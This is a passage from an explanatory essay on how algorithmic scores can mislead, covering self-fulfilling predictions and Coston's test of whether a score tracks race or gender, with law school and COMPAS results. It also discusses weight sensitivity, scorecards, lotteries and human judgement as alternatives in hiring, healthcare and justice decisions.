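Better auditing would catch someone who fakes a step count, but it wouldn't help someone who misses the opera to get their steps in. Nguyen admits that value capture is often voluntary and that step counters do seem to make people walk more. He also accepts that a simple, shared number is worth its drawbacks for some goals, such as cutting carbon emissions. In his 2026 book *The Score*, he asks why scores are so enjoyable in games and so often dispiriting at work. One difference is that players can put a game's goal aside when the game ends, while a grade or ranking continues to affect the rest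 of a person's life.

### Scores that change what they predict

A score can also affect the outcome it predicts even when no one is trying to raise the score. Burk (2021), in *Algorithmic Legal Metrics*, uses credit scores and law-school rankings to argue that some metrics help create the facts they are supposed to measure. A school that falls in the rankings attracts fewer strong students and less money, and may then deserve its lower place. Burk argues that publishing how such a score works can make the effect stronger, although people often propose transparency as a remedy.

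A self-fulfilling score appears to become more accurate, whereas a measure subject to Goodhart's law loses its connection with the outcome. Suppose a hiring score is worthless, but a firm gives extra training to new clerks who scored at least 7. If training raises the chance of promotion from 10 to 30 per cent, clerks with high scores will be promoted three times as often as the others. The firm will see this as proof that the score works, and anyone who retrains the software on these records will build the error into it.

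Acting on an accurate risk score can make the score look wrong. Suppose a hospital's score correctly identifies patients who have a 40 per cent chance of an emergency admission, and extra nursing cuts that to 20 per cent. If 25 per cent of the patients just below the cut-off for extra nursing have an emergency admission, the patients with higher scores will have a lower rate of emergency admissions. An auditor who didn't know about the nursing might conclude that the score was useless and recommend dropping it. To find out how good the score is, the hospital would have to look at similar patients who didn't get the extra nursing, but leaving patients out becomes harder to justify the better the programme works.

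## Ways to check a measure and to keep more of the information

A firm can learn a lot about a hiring score from past records before it rejects anyone because of the score. The easiest check is to change an irrelevant detail and see whether the score changes. According to Narayanan, Retorio, a program that assesses people from videos, gave the same video a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. But a score that passes this check can still measure the wrong thing, as the hospital algorithm that predicted cost did.

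### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong outcome

Suppose a firm wants its score to predict good ratings from supervisors and doesn't want it to pick out men. The score could be slightly related to gender without being at fault, for example if the men who applied happened to have more experience. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, therefore proposes a test of whether a score predicts the right outcome better than the wrong one. It works like this:

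1. The firm names an acceptable outcome (a good rating) and an outcome the score shouldn't track (being a man), and collects records that contain the score and both outcomes.
2. It uses some of the records to turn the score into a separate probability for each outcome. A score of 70 might mean an 80 per cent chance of a good rating and a 60 per cent chance of being a man.
3. For each remaining person, it calculates a loss for each outcome, such as −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. For a man with a good rating, the losses are −ln 0.8 = 0.22 for the rating and −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for gender.
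4. It subtracts the first loss from the second. Here the difference is 0.29, and a positive difference means that the score predicted the rating better.
5. It uses a standard statistical test to check whether the differences are positive too consistently to be due to chance. If they are, the score passes.

If the firm has several acceptable outcomes, it ranks the losses for each person and checks whether the outcome it wants to avoid tends to have the highest loss. If it tests several scores, it must set a stricter standard for each, because one might pass by luck.

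The test rarely passes a bad score, but it may fail a good one if there are too few records, so Coston treats a failure as inconclusive. A firm whose score fails should first collect more data and then reconsider what it is trying to predict, rather than adjust the model until the score passes.

Coston tried the test on American law school records. The main model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The table shows how often the model correctly ranked two students when only one of them had the outcome. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

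| Outcome | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| First-year grades above the median | 63% |
| Final grades above the median | 65% |
| Passing the bar exam | 76% |
| Being White | 89% |
| Gender | 50% |

The model passed the test for gender but not for race, which was the outcome with the lowest loss for 91 per cent of students. Coston also tested a version designed to hide race, and it didn't pass either.

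The result for race is partly due to the fact that 93 per cent of the students in the data were White. Suppose a score contained no information about race but correctly gave half the students a 70 per cent chance of good grades and the other half a 30 per cent chance. Its average loss would be 0.61 for grades but only 0.25 for race, because it would give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being White. The score wouldn't pass, even though it couldn't tell White students from anyone else. Step 2 is supposed to correct for such imbalances but doesn't seem to do so completely. The percentages in the table don't depend on how common each outcome is, so they are better evidence that the main model tracked race. The version designed to hide race is harder to judge, because the imbalance alone could have stopped it from passing.

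Coston also tested COMPAS, the program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, with a new arrest within two years as the acceptable outcome. COMPAS narrowly failed the test for race (a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025), and it also failed for being under 25. It put pairs of defendants in the right order 70 per cent of the time for arrest and 69 per cent for youth, so it may do little more than identify young people.

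A score that passes the test could still be a poor measure. COMPAS could pass by predicting arrests very accurately, even though arrests are a poor record of crime. The hospital algorithm might have passed a test that treated high cost as the acceptable outcome and race as the one to avoid. The test also covers only the unwanted outcomes that someone thought to name. It includes only people whose outcomes were recorded, so a firm can test its score only on the applicants it hired.

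### When every recorded outcome is a proxy

In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) give broader advice on evaluating systems when nobody has recorded the outcome that matters. They suggest repeating the evaluation with several proxies. A hiring score that predicts ratings, promotions and output is better supported than one that predicts ratings alone, provided the three don't all depend on one supervisor's opinion. They also recommend varying the assumptions about how a proxy relates to the construct. For example, a firm could check whether its conclusion would still hold if supervisors overlooked one in five of the best workers.

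Better data are sometimes possible to collect but expensive. A hospital could pay to assess its patients' health needs in detail, whereas nobody can observe every crime. Liu and colleagues warn that collecting more data can also mean more surveillance, which is a serious drawback in areas such as child welfare.

They mainly argue that evaluators should study what happens when people use a prediction, as well as how accurate it is. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that an advising programme based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out of school suggested that it had little or no effect, and measuring accuracy on past records wouldn't have revealed this difference between the two programmes.

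Testing can also lead an organisation to reject a measure before it causes problems. *proxymate* (2026) describes a proxy-checking tool that Meta has used in several projects. In two of them, every candidate proxy failed, which stopped the company from using a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes. Meta has the resources to start again, but a clinic with one analyst and a deadline may find it much harder to accept that none of its data is suitable.

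### Showing how the ranking depends on the weights

A firm whose measures pass these tests still has to combine them, but it can at least show how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose it has two openings and five finalists, each graded from 1 to 10 on three qualities, and its managers consider three sets of weights defensible. In the second and third sets, one quality gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each.

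| Applicant | Skill, reliability, teamwork | Equal weights | Half on skill | Half on reliability | Gets a place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 9, 8, 7 | 8.00 | 8.25 | 8.00 | Always |
| Jack | 10, 5, 6 | 7.00 | 7.75 | 6.50 | If skill counts for half |
| Kim | 5, 10, 5 | 6.67 | 6.25 | 7.50 | If reliability counts for half |
| Leo | 7, 7, 8 | 7.33 | 7.25 | 7.25 | With equal weights |
| Mona | 5, 6, 5 | 5.33 | 5.25 | 5.50 | Never |

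The firm can hire Ines and reject Mona without defending its weights, because no choice of weights would change either result. But the second place goes to a different applicant under each set of weights. If the firm published only the equal-weight scores, Jack would see that he lost to Leo by 0.33 points and might assume that Leo was simply better.

A sensitivity report like this can cover the choice of target as well as the weights. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that a lender that wants to predict default must still decide how many months of missed payments count as default. The lender could report which borrowers would get a loan under one definition but not another.

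Recalculating a weighted sum takes seconds, though a new target usually requires training a new model. Deciding which alternative weights or targets are defensible is harder. A firm that wanted to hire Leo could test only weights close to equal and report that changing the weights did not affect his place. The firm could prevent this by choosing the range of weights before anyone sees the applicants' grades.

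### Keeping the separate grades

The firm could also drop the total and give managers the grades themselves. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, propose something similar for organisations choosing between AI systems. Their scorecard draws on a list of things people need for a good life, such as bodily health, freedom of thought and play, adapted from the work of Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The organisation picks the items relevant to its decision and assesses each separately, using numbers where good ones exist and descriptions otherwise.

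In one of Jenkins and Nericcio's examples, a hospital is choosing between two programs that look for diabetic eye disease. One might miss more cases, while the other might send more healthy people for unnecessary treatment. The scorecard would show this difference, which a single accuracy figure could hide. They accept that someone must still use judgement to weigh the two kinds of error.

Their examples don't show that people make better decisions with a scorecard. The research begun by Meehl and Dawes gives some reason to doubt that they do, since it suggests that people combine information inconsistently. A firm might do best to choose between applicants by a fixed rule and keep the grades for later decisions, such as whether a new clerk needs training.

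Rules that use minimum thresholds preserve some of the information in a profile, and the thresholds can be combined into categories simple enough for the public to discuss. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. When vaccines were scarce, officials gave priority to groups, for different reasons, instead of ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. Health workers were at high risk and had shown courage, essential workers kept the economy running, and people with weak immune systems were more likely to die if infected. Nobody had to convert courage and risk into a common unit, and people could argue about the order and estimate when their turn would come.

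But categories are crude, and well-organised groups can lobby to be included in them. Using categories can also lead to more deaths. Narayanan cites a study that argued that vaccinating the most socially active people first would save vastly more lives than starting with the oldest. He doesn't conclude that this would have been right, because it would have rewarded people for socialising and made frail people wait.

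### Drawing lots

A firm with two places can use a partial ranking even if it can't rank Jack, Kim and Leo against each other. It could hire Ines, who ranks above all three, and draw lots among them for the other place.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend draws of this kind. They rely on John Broome's theory of fairness, and part of their argument goes roughly like this:

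1. People can have a claim to something scarce, such as a kidney or a job, because of their need or merit.
2. Someone with a slightly weaker claim than another person still has a claim.
3. A strict ranking gives that person no chance at all.
4. A lottery that gives better odds to people with stronger claims respects everyone's claim to some extent.

If two patients need one kidney and their claims have strengths of 0.51 and 0.49, a weighted lottery gives them chances of 51 and 49 per cent. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery could give a medicine to someone who would only lose a finger without it, while another person who needed it to survive died, which would be very unfair. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places directly to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots for the remaining places among people near the cut-off.

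They tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, supposing that an agency could help a quarter of them and wanted to reach those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Overall, 44 per cent were out of work that long, compared with about 63 per cent of the quarter with the highest predicted risk. In the partial lottery, the eighth with the highest predicted risk got help automatically, and the agency drew lots for the remaining places among the next quarter of the list. This lowered the 63 per cent figure by only 0.8 percentage points. The drop was probably small because the predictions weren't very accurate, so a lottery would lower the figure more where predictions are better.

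Lotteries can also stop the same people from being rejected everywhere. Suppose four employers use the same software to rank the same applicants, and each interviews the top 25 per cent. The other 75 per cent get no interviews. If each employer instead held its own lottery, with an equal chance for every applicant, only 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 32 per cent, would get none. Partial lotteries have a smaller effect. In one simulation by Jain and colleagues, the share of people rejected everywhere fell by more than 20 per cent under a partial lottery that reduced the average success rate by 2 per cent.

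However, *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that a decision-maker with a complete and trusted set of probabilities never needs a lottery to get the best expected result. If a firm expects Jack's work to be worth 7.2 and Leo's 7.1, tossing a coin gives an average of 7.15, which is worse than choosing Jack.

The case for drawing lots is stronger when the firm doesn't know how likely each set of weights is to be right. Drawing lots gives it a one-in-three chance of picking the best of the three applicants whichever weights are right, while choosing Leo picks the best only if equal weights are right.

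Goldberg and colleagues suggest giving each candidate a range of scores, which could come from different ways of combining the grades, and treating candidates with overlapping ranges as unranked. Jack's range, 6.50 to 7.75, overlaps with Kim's and Leo's, while Ines's range is above all three and Mona's is below them. A firm should check for dominance first. Someone with Jack's grades but one point less for teamwork would clearly be a worse applicant than Jack, but their range of 6.25 to 7.50 would still overlap with his.

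Research funders already use lotteries, including New Zealand's Health Research Council since 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation since 2019. Many funders draw lots among all proposals above a minimum standard, so an outstanding proposal can lose to an adequate one. The Swiss foundation draws only among proposals whose estimated range overlaps the funding line. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) acknowledges that the width of that range was a political choice, meant to keep the draw small. Someone must still decide which candidates are too close to separate.

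Some lottery designs are also unstable. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a finding that a tiny change in one review can turn a fixed choice into a draw among all applicants. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) notes that when some people's needs are much more acute than others', ignoring the difference may be ethically or politically unacceptable. Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries in criminal justice because a court must judge each defendant separately. They also reject the argument that inconsistent human decisions already provide enough randomness, because prejudice makes some groups lose more often than others.

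If a hospital used a lottery to decide which borderline patients got extra nursing, it would also get the randomised comparison that the study of the cost algorithm lacked.

### Letting affected people choose the weights

The people a score affects could help decide what goes into it. Members of the public already supply the weights for the EQ-5D, but they don't choose its five dimensions, and most of them haven't experienced the health states they assign values to.

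Narayanan describes an American survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that shows how such an exercise can change a debate. Judges who decide whether to jail a defendant before trial have to weigh the defendant's freedom against the risk of crime. Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers produce a weight for comparing the two harms. For example, if people think being robbed is as bad as three days in jail, then jailing someone for 30 days does as much harm as ten robberies, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than ten.

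The real answers implied that even short periods in jail do grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that detention would be justified only if a defendant posed an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing risk assessment could identify such people. Researchers who had only compared the accuracy of judges and algorithms had not addressed how much risk justifies detention.

The survey was limited because the researchers chose the two harms in advance, so respondents influenced only the weights. Respondents' choices were hypothetical, and no court had to follow them. Other methods might give different answers. Evidence from hiring would be more useful to the firm in the example, but nobody seems to have run a comparable trial in which job applicants chose the qualities and weights.

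People may also find it hard to state weights in the abstract. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials discover what they value by choosing between particular policies. The firm could show staff and past applicants the three possible pairs of new employees (Ines with Jack, Kim or Leo) and ask which pair they prefer and why, instead of asking whether skill should count for 33 or 50 per cent. It would still have to decide whom to invite and what to do when they disagreed.

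### Not automating the decision

Wang and colleagues think that many decisions shouldn't depend on these predictions at all. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Developers justify such systems by saying that they are accurate, fair and efficient.
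2. Seven problems undermine those claims. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the target may not match the construct, and the training data may not match the people the system is used on. Social outcomes are hard to predict, accuracy varies between groups, and people adapt to the score. Proper appeals also take up much of the time that automation was supposed to save.
3. These problems are common, and solving them usually means giving up what made the system attractive.
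4. So such a system should count as illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

To support the third step, Wang and colleagues examined eight systems, including Impact Pro and HireVue's hiring software, and found at least partial evidence of every problem in every system. They chose systems with serious consequences, and some of the partial evidence came from similar systems or from their own analysis, so the findings don't show how common the problems are elsewhere. The findings still support moving the burden of proof to developers, who have the data that critics usually lack. The presumption has exceptions. Wang and colleagues are much less worried about a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday, and they accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse.

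Narayanan adds that written rules can't anticipate every case. He describes a Facebook moderator who couldn't persuade her manager to remove a racist post, because the insult depended on pairing a photo with its caption and no rule covered that. Judges often overrule risk scores for reasons the designers left out, such as a young defendant's lower culpability. He thinks predictive tools should, for now, support human decisions instead of replacing them.

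He also questions whether better predictions are the best use of the money. Suppose a hospital has 300 places in its nursing programme, and 60 per cent go to patients who benefit. A better algorithm would raise that to 65 per cent, so 15 more patients would benefit. If the same money instead paid for 50 more places, and only half of those went to patients who benefit, the programme would help 25 more patients.

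The main reply is that people also reduce each other to simple categories. An interviewer who sorts 40 applicants into yes and no records less about each one than a score out of 100 would, and may not be able to say how they weighed each factor. The Danish caseworkers did something similar when they called a client "heavy". Wang and colleagues grant that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that people can make judgements without stating even vague goals. Narayanan accepts that ordinary interviews don't work very well either. He cites a study in which only 10 per cent of judges did better than an algorithm when they overruled it.

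Removing the software therefore doesn't bring back the lost information unless someone uses that information. A firm that goes back to interviews can have each interviewer record separate grades and reasons before making a recommendation. As with a program, it can then check how often two interviewers agree and whether their choices would change under other weights.
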